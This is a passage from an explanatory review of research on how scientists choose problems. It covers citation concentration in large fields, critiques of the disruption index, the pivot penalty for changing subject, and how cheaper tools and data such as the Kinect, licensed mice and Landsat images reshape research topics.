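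Citations can also concentrate on a few canonical papers that nearly everyone in a field cites. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined how this concentration changes as a field grows. They used about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, and measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it per year.

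In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The share going to the least cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly over 20%. The ranking of the most cited papers also changed less from year to year in large subjects. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between one year's 50 most cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

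New papers in large subjects were less likely than those in smaller ones to ever reach the most cited 0.1%, and those that did usually got there quickly. For papers from 1980, the predicted median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans took this to mean that papers in large subjects rarely become canonical gradually, through readers finding them in other papers' references.

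Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Readers and reviewers who face too many papers may make sense of each by relating it to work they already know, which encourages authors to present their research as an extension of famous papers. New ideas may also interfere with one another when they arrive too quickly. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, they set off many small avalanches that disrupt each other.

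Alternatively, fields may settle on good foundations as they mature, and then grow because of them. Chu and Evans, in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, accept that they can't rule this out directly. After adjusting for time and fixed differences between subjects, they still found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturing. At that rate a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, whereas the unadjusted rise is 0.49 (from 0.25 to 0.74), so well over half of it may have causes other than size. They also found that the same author cited the most famous papers more often when the field was larger, by about two percentage points for a tenfold increase. The effect is small, but it supports the idea that overload changes people's habits.

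Some of the stability could be purely statistical. In a small subject, the fiftieth most cited paper may receive only a handful of citations a year, so one or two more can move it several places in the ranking. In a large subject, the counts are higher and chance matters less, even if scientists behave the same way in both.

Citations have not always become more concentrated as science has grown. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that both concentration and the share of uncited papers fell over that period. It replied to Evans's earlier claim that online journals were narrowing what scientists cite. It compared years, not fields of different sizes, so it doesn't refute the later study, but it is evidence against any simple rule that more papers mean more concentration.

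### The dispute over disruption

Chu and Evans's most striking claim is that papers in large fields are less likely to displace earlier work. The evidence for this comes from the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. Suppose *n*<sub>i</sub> papers cite the paper in question but none of its references, *n*<sub>j</sub> cite both, and *n*<sub>k</sub> cite only the references. The index is

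*D* = (*n*<sub>i</sub> − *n*<sub>j</sub>) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + *n*<sub>j</sub> + *n*<sub>k</sub>).

The disruption index, *D*, runs from −1 to 1. It is higher when people cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on, which is assumed to mean that the paper has superseded that work. Chu and Evans found that *D* was positive for 49% of papers in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in those with 10,000 and 13% in those with 100,000.

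But *D* also depends on how many references authors list. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that papers have multiplied and their reference lists have lengthened, so *n*<sub>k</sub> can grow without limit and push *D* towards zero. Suppose 12 papers cite a paper without its references, 8 cite it with them and 80 cite only the references. Then *D* is 4/100, or 0.04. If 380 papers cite only the references, *D* falls to 0.01, even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed. Chu and Evans counted a paper as highly disruptive if *D* was at least 0.0256, so this paper would no longer qualify.

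Their other measure, whether *D* is positive, does not depend on *n*<sub>k</sub>, but longer reference lists can still affect it. The more references a paper and the later papers citing it have, the more likely those later papers are to also cite one of its references, which moves them from *n*<sub>i</sub> to *n*<sub>j</sub>. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) therefore treats the growth of reference lists as a basic source of error in the index.

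The same problem may explain the well-known earlier finding that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop it. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes that finding to the longer reference lists of large teams, and finds the opposite relationship with an alternative index.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the index altogether. They reanalysed data from another study and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive *D*, at 57.5% and 56%. China's share was 26.9%, although its researchers were at a similar career stage. Larrègue and Gingras think these gaps reflect differences in what people cite, rather than an extraordinary rate of breakthroughs in Iraq and Nigeria. They also note that three later papers are enough to give a paper a score of 0.33.

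Defenders of the index have mainly addressed a different claim, that science has become less disruptive over time. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported this decline in *Nature* in 2023. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributed it to database entries with no recorded references. Any such entry with at least one citation automatically scores 1, and these entries had come to make up a smaller share of the database. Most of the original documents did contain references, but these were missing from the database.

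Park and his colleagues contributed to Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. It summarises Park and his colleagues' reply to the criticism, in which they found a substantial decline using the critics' own data and regression. It also lists studies that don't rely on citations, including one that used the text of US patents. Those studies deserve more weight than the total of 105, because many of the others apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases and may share its errors. But even a real decline over time would not show that large fields cause it. The findings on disruption are therefore the weakest part of Chu and Evans's case. Their findings on the stability of the most cited papers don't use the index, so these criticisms don't apply to them.

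### What citations show about problems

According to Chu and Evans, the most cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. In it, Marion Bradford described a quick way to measure how much protein a sample contains. Someone who cites it has probably used her method, but may be working on cancer or on photosynthesis. Chu and Evans note that molecular biology has continued to advance during that time.

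Researchers can keep building on the same papers while moving quickly to new problems. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) sorted citations in computational research on language by purpose. It found that researchers increasingly built on the same set of papers, and interpreted this as a sign of "rapid discovery science", a term the sociologist Randall Collins introduced in 1994. In such a field, scientists agree on methods and move on to new problems instead of disputing old results.

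Scientists can also crowd onto one problem without concentrating their citations on the same papers. Twenty laboratories could race to solve one protein's structure while citing twenty different sets of papers for their techniques. Larrègue and Gingras add that there is still no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they cite, and that references also serve to persuade readers. Citations can show which work scientists find useful to mention, but measuring whether they crowd onto the same problems requires looking at what they study, as the research on genes does.

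### Imitation, importance or tools?

If scientists concentrate on certain genes because they agree that these are important, new evidence that other genes are important should attract scientists to them. This happened with BRAF and the two other kinases, which gained attention after geneticists linked them to disease, and Stoeger and colleagues found six genes whose publications had recently risen sharply for medical reasons. But Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of the genes that a US government programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of an article on the disease. Agreement about importance therefore explains some of the concentration, but researchers often fail to follow up signs that other genes are important.

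The availability of tools explains this failure better. A laboratory that finds 50 interesting genes in one experiment can immediately follow up those for which it can buy antibodies and probes, while the others may require years of preparation. The nuclear receptors support this explanation because so many of them started out equally unknown. But popular genes also attract more tools. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the availability of a plasmid (a ring of DNA used to work with the gene) in a major catalogue best predicted whether authors would highlight a gene. They cautiously suggested that laboratories make such materials for the genes they already study.

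Edwards told Akst that scientists usually justify making a tool for studying a protein by the protein's importance, but they can hardly show that it is important without the tool. A protein that gets an early lead can therefore keep it for decades, even if nobody is following a fashion. For example, the first member of a gene family, such as AKT1, typically has more publications than the second, such as AKT2, although the two are chemically similar.

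It is harder to demonstrate that scientists imitate each other, choosing a gene because others have chosen it. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014), a study of genes active in the brain, mentions a "bandwagon effect" as one possible reason why research is so uneven, alongside unusual biology in the neglected genes. Habit can look much like imitation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* suggests that scientists build on facts close to those they already know because these come to mind most easily. Two researchers with similar training could then choose the same gene without knowing of each other.

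One way to separate imitation from competition for credit is to see how scientists react when others take up a problem. A scientist who wants credit should find the problem less attractive, unless the newcomers bring useful tools or results, while an imitator should find it more attractive. Publication counts alone can't distinguish these reactions, because whatever drew the first scientists to the problem may also have drawn the later ones.

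Richardson and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether visibility affects which genes scientists study. The abstracts of large-scale studies would name a random selection of the genes found, including genes the researchers had not investigated further. If other scientists then took up the named genes more often than the rest, the difference would have to come from visibility, since the two groups would on average be equally important and have equally good tools available for studying them.

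## How often do scientists change subject, and what does it cost them?

Scientists may stay with familiar genes partly because switching is difficult. A biologist who has worked on one kinase for ten years has the right antibodies in the freezer, knows which experiments tend to fail and has colleagues who will vouch for the results. Much of this is useless for a different protein. Publication records show that most scientists who change topics do so in small steps, and that papers far from their authors' earlier work have less impact on average, but it is harder to establish why.

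### Keeping, adding and dropping problems

In "Problem Retention and Problem Change in Science" (1978), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn pointed out that scientists usually work on several problems at once. They therefore seldom change subject all at once. A scientist can add a problem to the set, which Gieryn called accretion, replace one (selective substitution), or neglect one and continue with the rest (selective disengagement). For example, an astronomer who studies variable stars might start a side project on quasars, then replace one of the stellar problems with a second quasar problem, and later let the remaining stellar work lapse. Over fifteen years, the astronomer would have become a quasar specialist without making a large move.

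Gieryn also described the advantages of keeping a problem. According to *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023), these include continuing to use the skills and research network a scientist has already built. A scientist who changes problems gradually can keep most of these advantages while building up new ones.

### How far physicists move

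Physics is a convenient field for measuring such changes, because the American Physical Society (APS) long used a standard scheme to classify the papers in its journals. The scheme has 67 main topics, such as superconductivity and nuclear structure. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, used it to study 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in these journals between 1976 and 2009. For each physicist, they recorded how much of the first eight papers and how much of the last eight fell under each topic. They treated the two records as vectors, *g*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>f</sub>, and defined the change of interest as

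*J* = 1 − (*g*<sub>i</sub> · *g*<sub>f</sub>) / (‖*g*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*g*<sub>f</sub>‖).

*J* is 0 if the mix of topics stays the same and 1 if the early and late papers share no topics. A physicist who starts entirely in superconductivity and ends up splitting their work equally between that and magnetism scores about 0.29.

The number of physicists fell roughly exponentially as *J* increased. Most had changed little, and a few had moved to completely different topics. Jia and colleagues traced this pattern to three regularities, and tested each by altering the publication records and measuring *J* again:

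- Heterogeneity: physicists return again and again to a few core subjects and touch on others only occasionally. When the researchers kept only the first paper on each subject, moderate changes became the most common.
- Recency: physicists are more likely to return to a subject they studied recently than to one from long ago, so they drift away from where they started. When the researchers shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, large changes became much rarer.
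- Subject proximity: a new subject is usually close to the old one. When the researchers replaced each physicist's subjects with randomly drawn ones, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal.

They then built a model based on Isaac Newton's description of himself as a boy picking up shells on the seashore. The seashore is a line of sites, some of which have shells. A few sites have many shells and most of the others have few. An imaginary scientist starts at a random site and is equally likely to move one step left or right. At any site with shells, the scientist picks one up, which represents publishing a paper. Each stretch of the shore has three topics, and neighbouring stretches differ by one. This walk produced a distribution of *J* similar to the real one.

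The model produces mostly small changes of subject even though its imaginary scientist has no ambitions and does not need to please referees. So that pattern alone is not evidence that scientists are penalised for large changes. But the model assumes that scientists can only move to a neighbouring site, and why they move such short distances is a large part of what needs explaining. Real scientists might stay close to their subject because they enjoy it, because distant subjects take years to learn, or because other people distrust newcomers.

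How much change researchers find also depends on how finely they divide the subject. Gautheron reports that Aleta and colleagues used the same classification to follow 103,246 physicists over 26 years, and found that most had gradually moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' seemingly opposite result if most physicists change their specific topics but stay within a broader one. Gieryn had already warned that findings about change partly reflect how widely the analyst defines a problem area.

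### More switching among the same number of topics

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in APS journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated clusters of linked papers as topics instead of using the official classification. A typical physicist had about four topics with three or more papers each, and for half of the physicists, the three largest topics contained over 70% of their papers.

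The researchers measured how often physicists changed topic from one paper to the next. Switching became more common until about the twentieth year of a career, then declined. Physicists who started their careers later in the century switched more often than those who started earlier, but worked on about the same number of topics.

A physicist can switch topics often without abandoning any of them. Six papers on topics A and B contain one switch if they are published in the order AAABBB, but five if the order is ABABAB. Zeng and colleagues interpret the trend as physicists working on several topics at once instead of one after another. The growth of research teams may have contributed, since someone who joins one colleague's project on lasers and another's on magnets will alternate between topics without leading work on both.

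The most productive tenth of physicists switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average afterwards. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less throughout. Early focus may help scientists produce more, and established scientists may be able to spread out without reducing their output. High output may also lead to switching later on, because a successful professor acquires students and collaborators, each with a different project. To explain the citation result, Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers look less like leaders in any one field.

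All of these physicists had published at least 50 papers, so the main sample leaves out anyone whose career ended because they switched subjects early. The results were similar for physicists with at least 20 papers and for computer scientists, but those samples also leave out short careers.

### When the field itself moves

Gautheron studied physicists who had a strong reason to change subject. The Large Hadron Collider, the largest particle accelerator ever built, started up in 2010 and produced no evidence of anything that existing theory had not predicted. Meanwhile, astrophysics offered new opportunities, including gravitational waves and underground searches for dark matter. Gautheron used the words in abstracts to sort research into 16 areas, and compared how 2,195 theoretical high-energy physicists divided their attention among these areas in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019.

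He measured change as the share of a physicist's attention that had moved to other areas. For the middle half of the group, this share was between 21% and 40%, though some of that is random variation. Dark matter gained attention, mainly from physicists who had worked on neutrinos or the electroweak force. String theory lost attention to black holes and to a related theory that connects gravity with particle physics.

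A scientist can make a large move on this scale without wasting much knowledge. One of the two physicists who moved most abruptly from neutrinos to dark matter first studied neutrinos from exploding stars. He later looked for dark matter through the gamma rays and neutrinos it should emit when its particles annihilate. Gautheron calls this use of old knowledge for a new purpose "conversion".

Physicists changed subject more if their own expertise covered many areas or their collaborators' expertise was unusually varied. They were more likely to move into an area if they had collaborators who knew it, especially if few people combined that area with their current one. Physicists with a large network of collaborators changed less, and those who had always stayed at the same institution changed slightly less, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Collider specialists changed least, perhaps because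 their machine will provide work for decades. Together with a physicist's main area, these factors explained only 15% of the variation in how much physicists changed subject.

Gautheron concludes that the effort of learning new subjects shaped physicists' moves. He compares the problem to supplying factories with ore from several mines at the lowest transport cost, with scientists' existing knowledge as the ore. The field shifted its attention in a way that required comparatively little new learning. His explanation is plausible, but physicists would also move to neighbouring subjects if they found those more interesting. The study also covers only people who kept publishing in high-energy physics, so it excludes anyone who left for finance or biology.

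### The pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what scientists lose by changing subject. Hill and Stein are the economists who studied races to solve protein structures. For each of millions of papers, the team compared the journals in its reference list with those the same researcher had cited in earlier papers. They used the same formula as Jia and colleagues did for *J*, with journals in place of topics. The resulting pivot score ranges from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no journals in common. For patents, the team used technology classes instead of journals.

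A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. In patents, the largest pivots were roughly half as likely as the smallest to have high impact. The penalty had grown over five decades, and papers with larger pivots were also less likely to be published.

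These results need not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that highly novel papers have a better chance of great success, because a paper can be new to its author without being new to science. A chemist who moves into neuroscience and runs a standard experiment has made a large pivot and a conventional contribution, while a neuroscientist may produce a very novel paper with a small pivot, by borrowing one technique from materials science. Hill and colleagues also found that large pivots drew less on established combinations of earlier work. Uzzi and colleagues found that the most successful papers were mostly conventional with a small unusual part, and a newcomer may be able to supply only the unusual part.

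The penalty is unlikely to arise only because weaker or less experienced scientists change subject more often. Hill and colleagues found it across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, with and without funding, and in different kinds of collaboration. It also appeared when they compared papers by the same person.

A scientist might pivot because an old line of work has stopped yielding results, in which case the next paper could have been weak even without the pivot. The team therefore looked at events that scientists had not planned. For example, some scientists had built on a paper that its journal later retracted, which gave them a reason to move away from it. Larger pivots were followed by weaker papers in these cases too.

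The COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, drew scientists towards a new subject, and papers on it had an advantage from the topic alone. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) compared biomedical subject terms before and after the outbreak, and found that those related to COVID-19 became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. Hill and colleagues also found that COVID-19 papers did unusually well, but that the ones further from their authors' earlier work did worse than the others. So the penalty does not arise only because scientists who change subject choose unpopular ones.

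Even during the pandemic, scientists who moved a long way from their usual subject differed in other ways from those who didn't. Virologists could continue experiments they had already set up, whereas an economist or physicist who wanted to contribute quickly might write a short modelling paper. Some of the penalty could come from writing this kind of hurried paper rather than from changing subject.

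Newcomers can also do very well, like the outsiders in Azoulay and his colleagues' study who entered a subfield after its star died. This is compatible with an average penalty, because those newcomers chose a particular moment to enter and may have come from nearby subfields with something specific to offer.

### Exploring first and settling later

The pivot penalty applies to single papers, and a change of subject that hurts a scientist's work at first might still help over a career. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues studied artists, film directors and about 20,000 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several of their most successful works in close succession. Before a streak, scientists tended to work on more varied topics than usual, and once it began they became more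 focused.

Exploration followed by focus seemed to lead to a streak, but neither did so alone. This may explain why Zeng and colleagues found lower output among physicists who switched often early on, since some of them may never have settled on a subject. It is less clear that exploring causes success. A scientist who happens on a promising result has good reason to concentrate on it, so the focus may follow from the discovery, and the earlier variety may partly reflect that nothing had worked yet.

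Heiberger, Munoz-Najar Galvez and McFarland (2021), in *Facets of Specialization and Its Relation to Career Success*, distinguished several kinds of specialization. They used more than 80,000 sociology-related dissertations from US universities, along with the graduates' later publications, to study who went on to supervise doctoral students. A narrowly focused dissertation made no substantial difference. Graduates were more likely to become supervisors if they combined topics in novel ways, and also if they later published consistently on the same themes, although consistency added less for those who published a great deal.

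A young sociologist could therefore do well with an unusual combination of topics, as long as their later work stayed with it. Consistency might help because it builds expertise or because it makes a candidate easy for a hiring committee to place, and the study cannot separate these two explanations. Becoming a supervisor also depends on getting a job at a university with doctoral students, so it measures career success more than scientific success.

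### Lost expertise, evaluators or preference?

Scientists may stay in their subject for three main reasons. They may lose expertise when they move and do worse work. Their work may be just as good, but reviewers, editors and readers may trust it less. Or they may prefer their current subject and would stay even if moving carried no penalty. Hill and colleagues' results fit the first two explanations, but citation counts don't separate the two, because citations depend on both a paper's quality and who notices it.

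One way to separate them is to study people who don't yet have much to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was applying in a different subject from their last degree. They measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts, and the average change of subject was about as large as the move from physics to astronomy.

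Applicants who pivoted had slightly lower grades. After adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and other characteristics, the researchers found that an average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The penalty is small, but these applicants had little professional reputation to lose, so the loss of an established scientist's standing cannot fully explain pivot penalties.

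Pivoters' results after admission suggest that committees had some reason for caution, probably because pivoters had more to learn. If committees had held pivoters to an unfairly high standard, those they admitted should have done better than other students. Instead, an average pivoter was about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time than a comparable student who had not yet finished. Pivoters published about as much, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to be among the top performers. But Xiang and colleagues warn that they cannot show that pivoting itself delayed graduation. Students with a taste for novelty, for example, might be more likely both to change discipline and to leave a programme.

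A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. On the main measure of distance, this difference could easily be due to chance, though it was statistically significant on two other measures. Even if the effect is real, the letter may work either by showing that the applicant has already learned some of the new subject or by reassuring a committee that distrusts outsiders.

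Other evidence suggests that evaluators are not generally biased against work that crosses disciplines. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found that interdisciplinarity was only modestly associated with how journals and reviewers judged a paper, and that the direction of the association depended on whether the paper was interdisciplinary in its topic or in the knowledge it drew on. Journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary favoured both kinds of paper. This evidence about pivots is indirect, because an author who has always worked between two fields can write an interdisciplinary paper without changing subject.

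An experiment could isolate evaluators' reactions by sending reviewers the same manuscript with randomly assigned descriptions of the author's earlier work, so that any difference in ratings would come from the description. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need a measure of quality that does not depend on reputation. They could use the Protein Data Bank's standard quality measures to compare newcomers' structures with structures of similar difficulty by experienced teams.

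Natural experiments such as retractions help researchers tell whether moving causes the penalty or whether scientists in trouble are more likely to move. They do not show whether the harm comes from lost expertise or from suspicious reviewers, because a scientist who moves unexpectedly faces both.

Preference is the hardest to detect in publication records, because a scientist who wants to move but fears the consequences leaves the same record as one who is content. In Gautheron's study, physicists with stable positions changed subject slightly less, even though they had the security to try something new. They may have liked their subjects, or they may only have been under no pressure to leave. Xiang and colleagues note that scientists tend to avoid large pivots even when substantial grants are available for particular topics, but that too could reflect either preference or concern about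 the consequences.

Hypothetical choices can show whether scientists stay with familiar subjects because they prefer them or because they expect unfamiliar ones to go worse. An investigator could offer scientists a familiar project and an unfamiliar one with the same time to completion, chance of publication and likely reception. Scientists who still chose the familiar project would be showing a preference for it, as long as they believed the investigator about the odds.

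## How far do tools, data and laboratory conditions decide the problem?

Scientists willing to take up an unfamiliar problem still need the means to work on it. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how cancer researchers brought together the necessary equipment, skills, money and readers, and argued that this was a large part of choosing a problem. Economists have since tested what happens to scientists' topics when a tool or dataset suddenly becomes cheaper.

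### Doable problems

In "Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research" (1987), Fujimura described scientific work at three levels: the experiment, which is a set of tasks; the laboratory, which runs several experiments with limited staff, money and materials; and the wider world of funders, journals, suppliers and colleagues. Fujimura considered a problem doable when all three levels fit together, and called this fit "alignment".

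Fujimura's second article on the subject, *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), includes a case in which a problem stopped being doable although the experiments still worked. Tumour virologists had found genes in certain viruses that turned cultured cells cancerous and caused tumours in laboratory animals. They had the skills and materials to continue. But the US National Cancer Institute was paying for most of the research because it expected viruses to explain many human cancers, and nobody had traced a naturally occurring tumour to these viral genes. A review committee severely criticised the institute's programme in 1974. The institute broke it up in 1980, and funding for cancer virus research declined.

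Many virologists then moved to a closely related problem, the genes in normal cells, including human ones, that can change into cancer-causing "oncogenes". New recombinant DNA methods (ways of cutting, joining and copying DNA) made it possible to isolate and test these genes in experiments. Virologists' laboratories could build on their experience with viral genes and add the new methods fairly cheaply. Funders were satisfied because the genes had an obvious connection to human cancer. The institute's director told Fujimura that he could interest members of Congress by telling them that they had such genes themselves, but that they would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics.

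The case supports Fujimura's claim that laboratory skill alone doesn't make a problem doable. However, the new methods arrived while the old funding was declining, so we can't tell how many virologists would have moved for either reason alone. Alignment also explains success too easily in hindsight, since any problem that a laboratory solved must have been doable. A stricter test would be to ask researchers which of the three levels was missing for each problem they were considering, then check whether they took up a problem when somebody supplied the missing part.

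### How standard methods started a rush

By 1984, scientists were talking about an oncogene "bandwagon". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 projects in 1987. Some of this growth may reflect relabelling, because the NIH had no category for oncogenes before 1983. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

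Fujimura attributed the speed of the change to a "package" of a theory and standard methods. Before the mid-1970s, separating pieces of DNA by size required a centrifuge and exceptional manual skill. Manufacturers then began to sell equipment for electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to pull the pieces through a gel, and many more laboratories could do such experiments. By 1982, researchers could follow recipes in a laboratory manual and order enzymes by post. One group of oncogene researchers received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician worked full-time making and sending them, until the group gave its stocks to a non-profit repository.

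Standard methods made the work cheaper, but researchers relied on the oncogene theory to choose which of a cell's many genes to study and to interpret the results. One researcher described the work as a series of obvious steps: identifying the protein that makes cells cancerous, cloning its gene and sequencing it. He added that money for sequencing was always available, even if the result might not solve the problem of cancer.

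This especially attracted people early in their careers. A senior investigator told Fujimura that new assistant professors have to produce preliminary data quickly, with little money, to win a first grant, so they add a small piece to a popular subject instead of attempting a fundamental problem. A graduate student who had studied immunology switched to an oncogene after his supervisor told him, "There's the funding, go for it."

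Established scientists could join without abandoning what they knew. One, who had spent his career studying how radiation makes cultured cells cancerous, sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA methods so that they could test whether radiation acts by altering these genes. The package opened a new line of research for him but drew money away from others, since the cancer institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years and expected no large budget increase. Its director said the cuts had scientific grounds.

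Fujimura drew on interviews, laboratory observation and documents up to 1986. This evidence shows well what made joining easy, but she studied a single rush that succeeded, and there may have been equally convenient packages that few scientists adopted. The oncogene theory was also a good one. Michael Bishop, one of its main advocates, shared the 1989 Nobel Prize in medicine with Harold Varmus for discovering that the viruses' cancer genes came from normal cells. So some scientists may have joined because they correctly judged the subject important, and would have done so even with harder methods.

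### A games controller in the laboratory

To separate the effect of a tool from the appeal of a subject, researchers need a tool that became available for reasons unrelated to the science. One such tool was the Kinect, a sensor Microsoft launched in November 2010 that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Within a week, a Spanish student had written free software that connected it to other devices. Engineers who studied motion sensing had previously used 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000, or had written complicated programs to infer depth from flat images. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of this work automatically.

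Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared publications in computer science and electrical engineering in the four years before and after the launch. They sorted each year's abstracts into roughly 50 topics, using an algorithm that groups words that often appear together. They then matched researchers who had worked on motion sensing with others who had similar publication records, collaboration and breadth of research.

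After the launch, the motion-sensing researchers published about 9% more papers than the matched group and covered about 5% more distinct topics a year, which is only about a sixth of a topic per researcher. The increase in topics was larger among those who had specialised most in motion sensing. One researcher, for example, adapted methods from computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. The sensor automated part of these specialists' work, but this seems to have freed them to study other problems instead of making them redundant.

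Newcomers to motion sensing appeared to change far more, publishing 65% more papers and covering 43% more topics than their matched group. But Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers as people who began publishing on motion sensing after the Kinect's launch. Researchers had to take up a new topic to count as newcomers, so they would probably have covered more topics than the matched group even if the Kinect had made no difference.

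Furman and Teodoridis partly addressed this by leaving out papers on motion sensing. The newcomers still published 36% more papers than the matched group and covered 21% more topics. However, researchers who enter a new area may be expanding their work generally, for instance because they have just hired several students. The estimate for the specialists is more reliable because they qualified as specialists before anybody knew that the Kinect would be useful. Even that estimate combines the effects of automation, a low price and heavy publicity.

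### Easier access to mice and satellite images

Sometimes a tool exists but is hard to obtain. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mouse. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue, and oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont's licences, even those for academics, were expensive and gave the company a claim on later products. Many scientists obtained oncomice informally, but laboratories could not share Cre-lox mice without a licence.

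The NIH reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that let the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, distribute the mice to academics under a simple licence. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. They linked each mouse to the article that first described it and counted later citations to that article, since researchers usually cite it when they use the mouse or compare results with it. The sample had 130 articles on mice covered by the agreements and 2,041 on mice whose availability had not changed, according to Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016).

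Annual citations to the affected articles rose by about 30% relative to the others. The increase was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been harder to obtain, than for oncomice (27%). Most of the overall increase came from new users. Citations rose by 38% from papers whose last author, usually the head of the laboratory, had not previously cited the article as last author. The increase from returning last authors was smaller and could have been due to chance. Citing papers with new keywords increased by 26%, while the number with only old keywords did not detectably change. Before the agreements, the affected articles had not been gaining citations faster than the others.

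These results suggest that limited access had restricted which problems scientists took up, as well as how much they published. But Aghion counted people as new if they were new to a particular mouse, so a geneticist who had worked with other mice for twenty years could count as a newcomer. The Cre-lox figure is also based on only 28 original articles. Murray and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as they might have if strict patent control had motivated people to make them.

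Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan found a similar pattern with data instead of animals in "Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science" (2020). They studied Landsat, a series of satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972, and linked about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places to see what happened when the images became cheaper and easier to share. Scientists published more research with Landsat images, and the increase was greatest among those in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions. Those who started using the images after access improved tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics.

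This result depends on who gained access. If the same laboratories had bought more images, they might have produced more studies of the places they already knew. The images also covered most of the Earth's land surface, so once the price fell, a little-studied district was about as easy to investigate as a famous one.

### Searching under the streetlight

The streetlight effect means searching where data or methods make searching easy rather than where the answer is most likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he dropped them elsewhere. Having data on only some human genes can cause this effect, and so could having accurate data on a project that is good but not the best.

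Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero developed this idea in "The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration" (2024). In their model, researchers choose among projects of unknown value. When data reveal a project that is good but not the best, researchers may explore less, and both individuals and the group can end up worse off than if they had no data.

Accurate information can harm a group of researchers, even though it can't harm a single researcher who uses it sensibly. In a simplified example, five researchers face five projects. One is worth 12, one is worth 7 and three are worth nothing, but nobody knows which is which. The researchers work for two rounds and see one another's results after the first. Several people can work on the same project without reducing its value to each.

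| What the data reveal at the start | First round | Expected total for each researcher | Do they find the best project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They try all five projects | 3.8 + 12 = 15.8 | Yes |
| A worthless project | They try the other four | 4.75 + 12 = 16.75 | Yes |
| The project worth 7 | They all choose it | 7 + 7 = 14 | No |
| The project worth 12 | They all choose it | 12 + 12 = 24 | Yes |

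Suppose everyone knows which project is worth 7. A researcher who tries one of the other four projects can expect only 3 in the first round, and so gives up 4. Trying it has a one in four chance of raising that researcher's second-round result from 7 to 12, an average gain of 1.25, so exploring is a bad choice for the individual. But the other four researchers would benefit from the discovery too, so the group's expected gain is 6.25, more than the 4 given up. With no data, everybody has to explore anyway, and the group finds the best project.

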